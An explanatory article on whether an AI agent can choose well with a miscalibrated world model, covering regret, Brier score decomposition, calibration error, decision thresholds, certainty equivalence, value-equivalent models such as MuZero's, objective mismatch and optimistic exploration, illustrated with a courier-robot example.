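# Can a goal-directed AI agent be effective while its world model is poorly calibrated?

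## What it means for an agent to be effective, accurate and calibrated

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a delivery robot or a language model that books flights. Theorists usually divide an agent into a world model, which predicts what will happen and in particular what follows from each action; a goal, which ranks the possible outcomes; and a rule for choosing an action based on both. The textbook rule is to take the action with the best expected outcome according to the world model. A poor world model often makes a poor agent, but an agent can still choose well when its probabilities are far off, and good probabilities don't guarantee good choices. Doing well and predicting well therefore need separate definitions.

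*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives usable formal definitions of an environment, a world model and an agent. An environment consists of states, actions and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities, with some bound on its error. An agent is a policy, which maps the history so far and the current goal to the next action. The definition of an agent doesn't mention a world model, and while some policies use one, others choose actions directly from the situation. The term "world model" is used more loosely elsewhere. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that it is also applied to video generators and learned simulators, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment.

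### A courier robot

Suppose a courier robot has two ways across town. The road always takes 20 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes when it is open and 40 when it is closed, because the robot then has to turn back. If the bridge is closed with probability p, it takes on average

10(1 − p) + 40p = 10 + 30p minutes,

which is less than 20 whenever p is below 1/3. That value is the robot's decision threshold, the probability at which the best action changes. The true p is 0.1, so the bridge averages 13 minutes and is the right choice.

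Regret is how much worse an agent does, on average, than the best available policy would do in the real environment, whatever the agent believes. A robot that takes the bridge has zero regret. A robot that puts p at 0.5 expects the bridge to take 25 minutes, so it takes the road to save 5 minutes, and its regret is 7 minutes a trip. Because regret is an average, taking the bridge is still the best policy even though the robot loses 20 minutes on a day when the bridge happens to be closed.

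An agent is effective if its regret is low over a stated set of goals and environments. Changing the goal can change which agent has regret. If a parcel must arrive within 25 minutes, taking the road succeeds every time and taking the bridge succeeds nine times in ten, so the robot that always takes the bridge is now the one with regret. For pass-or-fail goals like this, Richens and colleagues use a failure rate δ, where the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best policy's. For the robot that always takes the bridge, δ is 0.1.

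Richens and colleagues also require the bound to hold for every goal up to a given depth, meaning the number of sub-goals the agent must complete in order. Zhu instead defines the objective as expected reward averaged over environments and tasks. An agent can do well on average without meeting the bound for every goal. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues trained agents that kept their average failure rate to 4% on deep goals but failed completely at some individual goals.

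### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if their probabilities match the frequencies of events, so that about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance happen. Accuracy is how close the probabilities are to the truth in each case. The two can differ because calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that two forecasters can both be calibrated even if one puts tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and the other at 30%, because they sort the days into different groups.

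Accuracy is hard to score because nobody observes the true probability of rain, only whether it rained. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the usual solution, now called the Brier score. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, it is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Brier's original version counts rain and no-rain separately, so its scores are twice as large. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not game. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.3 expects a score of 0.21 from stating 0.3, and 0.30 from rounding down to 0.

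The score also splits into parts. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the version that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − informativeness + uncertainty

Suppose an event happens with frequency f(p) when the forecast is p, and with frequency b overall (the base rate). Miscalibration is then the average of (p − f(p))², informativeness is the average of (f(p) − b)², and uncertainty is b(1 − b). Meteorologists call miscalibration "reliability" and informativeness "resolution". Uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can reduce it.

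To show how the parts can vary independently, suppose for this comparison only that the bridge's closures depend on the wind. Out of 100 days, 20 are windy. The bridge closes on 10 of the windy days and none of the calm ones, so the overall closure rate is still 0.1. The robot receives a forecast each morning and accepts it without adjustment.

| Forecast of closure | Miscalibration | Informativeness | Uncertainty | Brier score | Average trip |
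|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every day | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 13 min |
| 1 on windy days, 0 on calm days | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 12 min |
| 0.5 on windy days, 0 on calm days | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 12 min |

The forecaster that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it gives the robot no information about how today differs from other days. The forecaster that states only 1 and 0 ranks the days perfectly by risk but is overconfident, since half of the closures it predicts with certainty never happen. This forecaster has the worst Brier score in the table, but the robot delivers parcels faster with it than with the base-rate forecaster, because it sends the robot to the road on exactly the days when the bridge would average 25 minutes. Reading every 1 as 0.5 removes all of its miscalibration, whereas no relabelling can help a forecaster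 that states the same number every day.

Real forecasters have made the same mistake. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on half of the occasions when the stated probability was 80% or more, and on 7% of those when it was below 20%. The forecasts were informative, but the stated probabilities were poorly calibrated. Siegert constructs an artificial example with six equally common true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.55. The forecaster is right about the first five but gives a probability of 1 when the true probability is 0.55. A constant forecast gets a better Brier score, and for this reason Siegert calls the overconfident one "useless". That is fair as a remark about the score, but a courier facing those six levels of closure risk would average 17.25 minutes with the overconfident forecast and 19 with the constant one.

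Calibration still matters. Gopalan and Hu prove that someone who has only a perfectly calibrated forecast to go on can do no better than treat its probabilities as correct, whatever the payoffs. That guarantee doesn't extend to overconfident forecasts. If the road took 31 minutes, the bridge would be the better choice even on windy days, but a robot told that the bridge is certain to be closed would still take the road. Its average trip would rise to 14.2 minutes, compared with 13 if it used the base-rate forecaster.

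### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers often report calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the standard recipe: sort the predictions into bins of equal width, take the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. In symbols, with n predictions of which nₘ fall in bin m,

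ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |frequencyₘ − average probabilityₘ|.

The base-rate forecaster scores 0, and the overconfident one scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a 5-layer design from the 1990s but worse calibrated. Its confidence was well above its success rate, while the older network's confidence matched its success rate.

Binning can hide errors because opposite errors within a bin cancel out, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If forecasts of 0.61 come true 80% of the time and an equal number of forecasts of 0.69 come true 50% of the time, a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 shows no error. The result also depends on the number of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the measured calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by up to about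 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's stated confidences cluster on a few values such as 95 and 100.

Calculating calibration error exactly, without bins, is also unreliable, because a tiny change in the forecasts can greatly change the result. Gopalan and Hu consider two cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A forecaster who states 0.5 for both has an error of 0. Changing the forecasts to 0.499 for the first case and 0.501 for the second makes them slightly more accurate but raises the error to 0.499.

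A worse problem with treating the number as a target is that a method can lower it by discarding useful information. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that had looked excellent by a measure of this type. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, the method cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score from 0.039 to 0.003 (on a scale multiplied by 100). But the share of images classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score more than doubled. The method had improved calibration by erasing distinctions between images, which moves a classifier towards the base-rate forecaster. Isotonic regression, a relabelling that never reverses the order of the forecasts, kept the share of correct answers at about 77% and still lowered miscalibration. So a low expected calibration error is weak evidence of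 a good world model unless a measure of informativeness accompanies it. Other measures weight miscalibration by the loss it causes someone who acts on the forecasts.

### Three things called a world model

All of these scores are computed from probabilities, and it is not obvious where to find an agent's probabilities. People use "the agent's world model" to mean at least three different things.

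A world model can be an explicit model inside a planner. In model predictive control, a common method in robotics, the controller uses its model to simulate possible action sequences, executes the first action of the best one, and then plans again. The game-playing system MuZero runs a tree search using a learned model. If the courier works like this, an engineer can read p = 0.3 directly from its model.

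Many agents have no such component, but we can still infer a probability from their behaviour. Suppose the courier is offered roads of various lengths. If it switches from road to bridge once the road takes more than 19 minutes, it acts as though 10 + 30p = 19, which again gives p = 0.3. Richens and colleagues build an algorithm from either-or choices of roughly this kind. They prove that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, the algorithm recovers the environment's real transition probabilities within a bounded error. They note that this shows the policy contains the information, but not whether the agent uses such a model, which they call its "subjective" model, to generate its actions.

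The easiest probabilities to collect from an agent built on a language model are the ones it states when asked. However, the answer usually comes from a separate run of the network, which may not use the same information as the process that produced the action.

The probability an agent states, the one it plans with and the one its choices imply can differ, and in language-model agents they do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows three cases from a simple grid world in which the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses probes, small predictors trained to read a quantity such as an opponent's hidden card from a network's internal activations. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the models' own statements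 in four out of five comparisons, and the models' actions did not reliably follow either the decoded or the stated beliefs. A courier robot could likewise state a probability of 0.1, plan with 0.3 and act as if it were 0.5. Calling its world model poorly calibrated would mean little without specifying which of the three was scored.

### The question in precise form

How accurate an agent's model must be depends on the goal. For the parcel with the 25-minute deadline, the courier needs to know only that the bridge sometimes closes, not how often. Richens and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, a policy can be optimal for every goal about the next state and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The accuracy needed also depends on the transition, since their bound allows large relative errors about rare transitions even in an agent that does well at long tasks.

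The effect of a calibration error also depends on the length of the task. A courier agent that puts the chance of a failed bridge crossing at 5%, when it is really 10%, still picks the right route on any single trip. But if a contract pays only when ten crossings in a row succeed, the agent estimates a 60% chance of fulfilling it when the true chance is 35%. Whether an agent can be effective with a poorly calibrated world model therefore depends on the errors in the model, the agent's goals, and the time horizon.

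## Why a wrong model can still lead to the right choice

An agent's beliefs affect the outcome only through its actions. Many different sets of beliefs lead to the same action, so an error in a belief often doesn't change how well the agent does.

### Decision thresholds

The courier robot takes the bridge whenever it puts the chance of closure below 1/3. The true chance is 0.1. A robot that believes 0.02 underestimates the risk fivefold and a robot that believes 0.30 overestimates it threefold, but both take the bridge and have zero regret. A robot that believes 0.35 takes the road and loses 7 minutes a trip, as much as one that believes 0.5.

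Once the belief is on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss depends only on how far the truth is from the threshold:

loss = 30 × |p − 1/3| minutes,

where p is the true chance of closure. If p were 0.32, a robot that believed 0.35 would still take the wrong route, but it would lose only 0.4 minutes, because the two routes would be almost equally good. A mistake about a close call costs little, and an expensive mistake requires a belief that is far from the truth.

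Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, found a similar threshold in simulation. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid, and they added random noise to its model's predictions of where things were. The success rate stayed level while the noise was small compared with a grid cell, then collapsed. Their planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, so an error of less than half a cell can't change the chosen move. The rounding is specific to that planner, but any agent that picks from a short list of actions can tolerate some error without changing its choice.

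### Preserving the ranking

An agent choosing among many actions estimates the value of each and takes the one with the highest estimate. Any distortion that keeps the values in the same order therefore leaves the choice unchanged. If the courier's model adds 15 minutes to every travel time, or doubles them all, the courier still picks the right route even though the forecasts are badly wrong.

The distortion has to preserve the order of the actions' average values, and preserving the order of the individual outcomes isn't enough. If the bridge is closed half the time, it averages 25 minutes, and the 20-minute road is better. A model that shortens the 40-minute trip to 25 minutes and gets everything else right still ranks the three possible trips correctly (10, 20 and 25 minutes). But it puts the bridge's average at 17.5 minutes, so the robot takes the wrong route.

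*ProWorld* (2026) describes a video model for testing robot control policies in simulated scenes, and this model is miscalibrated in a mostly harmless way. Across 12 pairs of policy and task, the simulated success rates fell in nearly the same order as the real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the rates themselves were inaccurate. On the line that best fits the results, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time gets a simulated rate of about 19%. An engineer can ignore this error when choosing the better of two policies, but not when deciding whether a policy is safe enough to use, because that decision compares the rate with a fixed standard.

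When errors might change the order, there is still a limit on the damage. Let V(a) be the true value of action a, let V̂(a) be the agent's estimate, and suppose that every estimate is within e of the truth. Write a\* for the best action and â for the one the agent chooses. Then

V(a\*) ≤ V̂(a\*) + e ≤ V̂(â) + e ≤ V(â) + 2e.

The outer steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because the agent chose the action with the highest estimate. So the agent loses at most 2e. The factor is 2 because the agent might underrate the best action by e and overrate its own choice by e. If the best action beats every other by more than 2e, the agent is certain to choose it. The courier's routes differ by 7 minutes, so errors of less than 3.5 minutes per route can't make the agent choose the slower one. If it judged the bridge at 16.6 minutes and the road at 16.4, each estimate would be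 3.6 minutes out. It would take the road and lose 7 minutes, just under the limit of 7.2.

The limit can also be far higher than the real loss. For the model that adds 15 minutes to every route, the limit is 30 minutes but the real loss is zero. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tighten the limit in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* by first rescaling and shifting the estimates to fit the true values as closely as possible. They call the largest remaining error the decision-relevant residual and prove that the agent loses at most twice that amount.

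They then tested whether this residual explains which improvements to a model lead to better choices. Their models predict what a robot's camera would show after each possible plan, and the planner picks the plan whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. At each state they fixed a set of 128 candidate plans and ran every one in a simulator, so that all the models were tested on the same options. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but it significantly improved the choice of plan in only 7. In a block-pushing task, a 23% fall in error closed half of the gap between the original model and a planner given the true outcomes. In a task with a cube, an equal fall in error did not improve the choices overall. Training changed 80% of the picks in that task, but improved only 13% and worsened 16%.

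This happened because much of the error was the same for every plan being compared. This shared error accounted for 35% to 83% of the variance in the original models' errors in estimating distance to the goal, and removing it can't change which plan looks best. On fresh test data, reductions in the remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in choices, compared with 0.61 for reductions in prediction error. But the proof applies only to the planner's own measure of distance to the goal, so it doesn't guarantee good choices if that measure is a poor guide to success at the task.

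### Certainty equivalence

Thresholds make some errors harmless when the agent has a short list of options. A controller that sets a motor's force can choose any value in a range, so even a slight change in its beliefs can shift its action. A different mechanism makes some of its errors harmless.

Suppose a robot has to push a trolley back towards a mark. The trolley is x metres away, a push moves it by u metres, and a random jolt w with average zero and variance σ² moves it a little more. The robot pays u² for the effort and then the square of the remaining distance. Its expected cost is

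u² + E[(x + u + w)²] = u² + (x + u)² + σ².

The variance is in a separate term that the push can't change, so the best push is u = −x/2 whatever the variance is. A robot that believes there are no jolts pushes exactly as hard as one that believes they are a hundred times stronger than they are. The first robot is about as overconfident as possible, because it is certain of a final position that the trolley almost never reaches, but it still has zero regret.

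This is a simple case of linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, with cost xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ at each step.

Over an unlimited horizon, the best action is u = Kx, and engineers can calculate K from A, B, Q and R without knowing how strong the noise is. Acting as though the model's best guess were certain is called certainty equivalence, and in this problem it does not worsen performance.

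The result depends on the conditions. If the robot sees the trolley only through noisy sensors, it must estimate the trolley's position, and the best estimate depends on how strong the noise is. If a staircase lies just beyond the mark, the penalty for overshooting is no longer quadratic, and the size of the jolts matters a great deal. Limits on the available actions also weaken the result. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that certainty equivalence remains optimal under such limits when the controller plans one step ahead, but for longer plans the proof covers only some starting states.

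Errors in A and B, which describe how the system moves, do affect the action. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that if these errors are at most ε, the extra cost grows only as ε². For example, suppose the trolley is 1 metre from the mark, and the robot wrongly believes that it will roll 20% further away on its own. The robot pushes it 0.6 metres instead of 0.5, and the cost, leaving out σ², rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If the robot believes the trolley will roll only 10% further, it pushes it 0.55 metres and the cost is 0.505. Halving the error cuts the extra cost to a quarter because the cost curve is almost flat near the best action.

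Because the extra cost scales with the square of the model's error, it also falls faster than the error as data accumulate. The error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so the extra cost shrinks in inverse proportion to the number itself. An earlier method planned cautiously for the worst case within the range of possible errors, and its guarantee improved only in proportion to ε. But Mania and colleagues stress that their result holds only when ε is small enough. The certainty-equivalent controller needs a much more accurate model than the cautious one before its stability can be guaranteed, so the cautious method is the safer choice when uncertainty is moderate.

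### Models built only to support choice

If an agent can do without much of a model's accuracy, its designers can try to train only the part that affects its choices. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, work out what that part is. The value of a policy in some state is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A model is value equivalent, in the sense they call "proper", if it gives every policy in some set the same value as the real environment does, from every state. An earlier definition was stricter and checked one step at a time. It required the model to give the right answer for

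E[r + γv(s′)],

the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for every policy in the set and every function v in a second set. If both sets include everything, only a perfect model passes. The proper version leaves room for many imperfect models even when it covers every policy, and Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy according to any of them is also the best policy in reality.

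For the courier, a model that predicts that the bridge always takes 13 minutes is value equivalent. The bridge actually takes either 10 or 40 minutes, so the model gives zero probability to both real outcomes. But it gets the average right, so the robot still chooses the right route. The equivalence holds only for that one goal. If the parcel must arrive within 25 minutes, the model predicts that both routes are certain to succeed, so the robot has no reason to prefer the road.

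The guarantee also depends on which policies the set includes. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out a single deterministic policy can break it, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might underestimate its value. An agent that learns from its own experience is likely to have such gaps, because its data mostly covers policies it has already tried.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known agent with such a model. One part of MuZero's network turns the current position into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third part estimates a value, such as the likely winner, and a policy, meaning which moves look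 promising, from any hidden state. MuZero chooses its moves by searching a tree of these hidden states.

To train the network, the program takes a stretch of past play, encodes the first position, and feeds in the next five moves that were played. At each step, it adjusts the network to bring the predicted reward closer to the actual reward, the predicted value to the result that followed, and the predicted policy to the moves that the tree search favoured. Training does not require the hidden state to match the board or to contain enough information to reconstruct it.

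MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. It also set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model supported search as well as a perfect simulator did, even when search time per move rose from the 0.1 seconds typical of training to 10 seconds. Extra search helped much less in Atari, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that this might be because the model was less accurate.

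### What MuZero's model learned

Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss pushes its model towards value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close the model gets. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total the sequence actually earned.

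The researchers first tested each model on the policy that had generated its training data. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon approached the length of the training sequences, which was 5 steps in Breakout and 10 in the other two games. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy they had the most data about. The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The errors were larger for less likely sequences.

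Models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent developed later, with large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ. These errors limit what planning can discover, since a longer search won't find a good strategy if the model gives it a low value.

He et al. confirmed this by running the tree search with the learned model and with the true one. They replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model. They also ran the search with and without the policy prior, the network's initial estimate of which moves are promising. Without the prior, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, it did better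 than following the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than with the true model, and it did no better in Breakout.

In AlphaZero, the prior mainly saves time. In MuZero, it also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues found that in Cart Pole, errors along the simulated paths were smaller with the prior than without it. MuZero can play well with a model that is wrong about many actions because the prior stops the search from spending much time on them. He and colleagues speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer representation of values and policies, and only a little by finding new strategies. They studied MuZero's original training method, so their results may not carry over to later versions with additional training signals.

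*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes agents for two board games and three Atari games that also learned to reconstruct the observation from the hidden state, which let the researchers see what the model was predicting. These models, too, became less accurate over longer simulations, but the agents still performed well because planning corrected many of the errors. The agents learned better hidden states in the board games than in Atari, which fits the earlier finding that extra search helps more in Go.

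### Objective mismatch

Most agents that plan with a learned model train it only to give a high probability to whatever happens next. A controller then uses the model to earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues examined this method by training 1,000 models for Cart Pole and 2,400 for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. On test data that covered the full range of states, they found no clear relationship between a model's predictive score and the reward it earned, but on data from expert behaviour, models with higher scores tended to earn more reward.

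The researchers also searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They started with a Cart Pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the predictive score. The reward fell to 98, while the score slightly improved. Because they were looking for this failure, the experiment shows only that it is possible. The large set of ordinary models is better evidence of how often predictive score and reward diverge. To address the mismatch, they gave more weight to training data near the best path, and the agent then learned from fewer examples, but this method requires knowing the best path in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several families of proposed solutions.

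Wang and colleagues found that one cause of the mismatch is that some errors don't affect the task. Twelve numbers describe the state of their grid world, but only six matter, such as the position of the key. The other six include the position of a wandering object that never gets in the way. Two models had total errors that differed by only 1%, but one succeeded 97% of the time and the other 37%, because the first made its errors about the irrelevant numbers and the second mainly about the relevant ones. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error about the relevant numbers. Relevance also depended on the task, and the ranking of the models reversed when the researchers changed the rules so that a previously meaningless colour showed which of two goals was safe. The researchers knew which numbers were relevant because they had built the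 world. When they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model instead, the method failed.

### Video models and robot tasks

Tian, Finn and Wu (2023) report a similar mismatch in models that predict video in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*. Their test, VP², has 310 simulated robot tasks in 11 categories and always uses the same planner, so differences in success come from the video model. In a preliminary study, they compared success with standard measures of video quality, including FVD, which scores how closely a set of generated videos resembles real ones. They trained each model to match pixels, in some cases with an added "perceptual" objective that rewards realistic-looking images.

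| Task | Video model | Perceptual objective | FVD (lower is better) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a slide | SVG′ | none | 22.5 | 58% |
| Open a slide | SVG′ | light | 4.9 | 10% |
| Push a block off a table | FitVid | none | 20.5 | 50% |
| Push a block off a table | FitVid | light | 9.8 | 75% |
| Push a block off a table | FitVid | heavy | 7.3 | 83% |

FVD was a good guide to success at pushing the block, but the model with the best FVD was among the least successful at opening the slide. Tian and colleagues give an example of how a sharp video can mislead a planner, in which a model showed the slide moving by itself. If the slide opens in the prediction whatever the robot does, the planner has no reason to push it.

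*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger video generators. It gave them to simulated agents that had to recognise partly hidden objects, find a place from a photograph, answer questions about a building, or move things with a robot arm. In the recognition task, an agent succeeded 50.3% of the time without a video model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, which has 14 billion parameters. SVD, about a tenth of the size, raised success to 61.0% after extra training on actions and the views that followed them. A commercial generator without that training did best, at 64.8%, so the extra training was helpful but not essential. With the robot arm, the best video model raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, which is four more successes in 200 attempts.

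Success in the recognition task tracked "controllability" well and visual quality poorly. Zhang and colleagues scored visual quality with programs that rate how attractive and sharp an image is, without comparing it to what really happened. They scored controllability by comparing the predicted view with the view the agent actually got after its action, so controllability measures accuracy. The result is therefore evidence that predicting the effects of actions accurately does help.

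*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score for each of 14 models. The score correlated at 0.83 with human judgements of the videos, 0.60 with how useful the videos were for training robots, and 0.36 with success when the model planned the robot's actions. The last figure is very uncertain because it comes from only six of the models. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that whether a model ranks policies correctly is more informative than whether it gets the pixels right.

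How accurately a model predicts the next step can be a poor guide to how well it works for longer plans, where errors can accumulate. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one model, LeWorldModel, whose one-step errors differ by a factor of seven. With a distant goal, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took as input, and three versions are too few to tell which difference was responsible. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which is a perfect model, and planning still failed when the target was more steps away than the planner looked ahead.

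### Whether a more accurate model can be worse

The LessWrong post *More accurate models can be worse* uses two stories to argue that a model with more information can be less useful to an agent. In the first, a villain replaces a hungry tourist's map with a thick book that lists where every resident of the city lives. The book contains far more information than the map, but the tourist can't use it to find lunch. The book might still help with other goals, so the second story describes a case where having more information is worse for almost every goal. The tourist, now locked in a room where entering a wrong password is fatal, trades the book for a library about the room's deadly machinery, then learns that the password was in the book. The library contains more information, but the tourist needed the password to stay alive, which almost every goal requires.

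One commenter replied that a model's accuracy is meaningless in the abstract. Any test of accuracy needs a set of questions, and the natural set for an agent is the questions it asks while deciding what to do. On those questions, the tourist map is the more accurate of the two. The post's writer answered that developers in practice measure accuracy on whatever data they have, and that the data an agent encounters depends on its own decisions. The commenter also acknowledged that nobody knows in advance exactly what the agent will ask.

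The commenter is right about the two stories, and the experiments support the same conclusion. Predictive scores were a better guide to reward on expert data, error about relevant things predicted success in the grid world, and video models helped more when they predicted the effects of actions accurately. A harder case, from another comment, is database software that estimates the resources needed for several ways to run a query and picks the one with the lowest estimate. More detailed statistics usually help, but occasionally they lead the software to pick a worse plan, even though they describe exactly what it needs to know.

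Suppose the courier robot's model overestimates the time for both routes by 10 minutes, so its estimates are 23 minutes for the bridge and 30 for the road. The robot takes the bridge, which is the right choice. An engineer then corrects the road estimate to 20 minutes but not the bridge estimate. The total error has halved and neither estimate has got worse, but the robot now takes the road and loses 7 minutes a trip. The 2e bound hasn't improved, because the larger error is still 10 minutes.

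The commenter's reply still works if we judge the model by the difference it predicts between the routes' travel times. Before the correction, the model correctly predicted that the bridge would be 7 minutes faster, but afterwards it predicted that the bridge would be 3 minutes slower. The residual that Lu and colleagues propose captures this error, rising from zero before the correction to above zero afterwards. But developers can check such differences only for the actions and goals they think of testing, and an agent with a new goal may have to compare actions that nobody tested.

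## When biased beliefs improve results

A wrong belief that doesn't change an agent's choice neither helps nor harms it. But some researchers claim that an agent can do better with biased beliefs than with accurate ones. Their examples come mainly from machine learning, where optimism helps agents explore, and from evolutionary biology, where a bias may help an animal survive. In most of these examples, an agent with calibrated beliefs could get the same benefit by changing how it decides. The main exceptions are cases where a belief affects the world other than through the agent's choice of action.

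### Optimism in exploration

Suppose the courier robot has two shortcuts and doesn't know how often each one gets a parcel there on time. Shortcut A has worked 50 times out of 100, and shortcut B has worked once out of four. A robot that always takes the option with the better record will now stick to A. If B's real success rate is 70%, the robot will never find out because it will never try B again, and it will lose 0.2 on-time deliveries per trip on average.

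This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly picks from several options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the one it picks. A standard solution is to act on an optimistic estimate called an upper confidence bound. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a common version known as UCB1 picks the option with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

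where t is the total number of choices so far and n is the number of times the agent has picked that option. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it is largest for options the agent has rarely tried.

After 104 trips, A scores 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 and B scores 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77. A success rate of 1.77 is impossible, but the robot tries B again because B has the higher score. If B really does succeed only a quarter of the time, its score drops below A's after about 27 more trips, and the robot has lost about seven deliveries. A robot that wrongly abandons B loses 200 deliveries over the next 1,000 trips. An agent tends to correct an overestimate because it tries the option and sees the result, but an underestimate can last forever if it stops the agent from trying the option.

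The same reasoning gives a limit on regret. The bonus is large enough that an option's true average rarely differs from its observed average by more than one bonus. When that holds, the best option scores at least its true average, m\*. If the agent picks an option with true average m, that option must score at least m\* too, but it can't score more than m plus two bonuses. So

m\* − m ≤ 2√(2 ln t / n), which gives n ≤ 8 ln t / (m\* − m)².

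Each time the robot picks the worse option, it loses m\* − m deliveries on average, so its total regret is at most about 8 ln t / (m\* − m). With a gap of 0.2, this bound is about 370 deliveries over 10,000 trips and 550 over a million. A robot that never returned to B would lose about 2,000 deliveries over 10,000 trips and 200,000 over a million.

The robot can use the inflated score only to choose, and keep a separate, uninflated estimate of B's success rate as its belief. Thompson sampling, another successful method, doesn't inflate anything. For each option, the agent draws a random success rate from its probability distribution over that option's possible rates, then picks the option with the highest draw. Because the agent is very uncertain about B, B sometimes gets the highest draw, and the agent learns more about it.

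### Unequal costs of error

In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed that natural selection favours biased judgement when one kind of mistake is more harmful than another. Engineers make fire alarms sensitive enough to give some false alarms because missing a fire is worse. Haselton and Buss argue that people evolved similar biases, even where these make mistakes more frequent.

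Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, put the theory in mathematical form. An animal sees something that could be a snake or a stick, and it must decide how much evidence to require before it jumps away. They measure the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the sight would be if the object were a snake, divided by how probable it would be if the object were a stick. If correct judgements cost nothing, the animal should jump when this ratio exceeds

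(P(stick) / P(snake)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

In their example, there are nine sticks for every snake, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and missing a snake does 50. The animal should therefore jump whenever what it sees is more than 9 × 1/50 = 0.18 times as typical of a snake as of a stick. That includes sights that are five times more typical of a stick.

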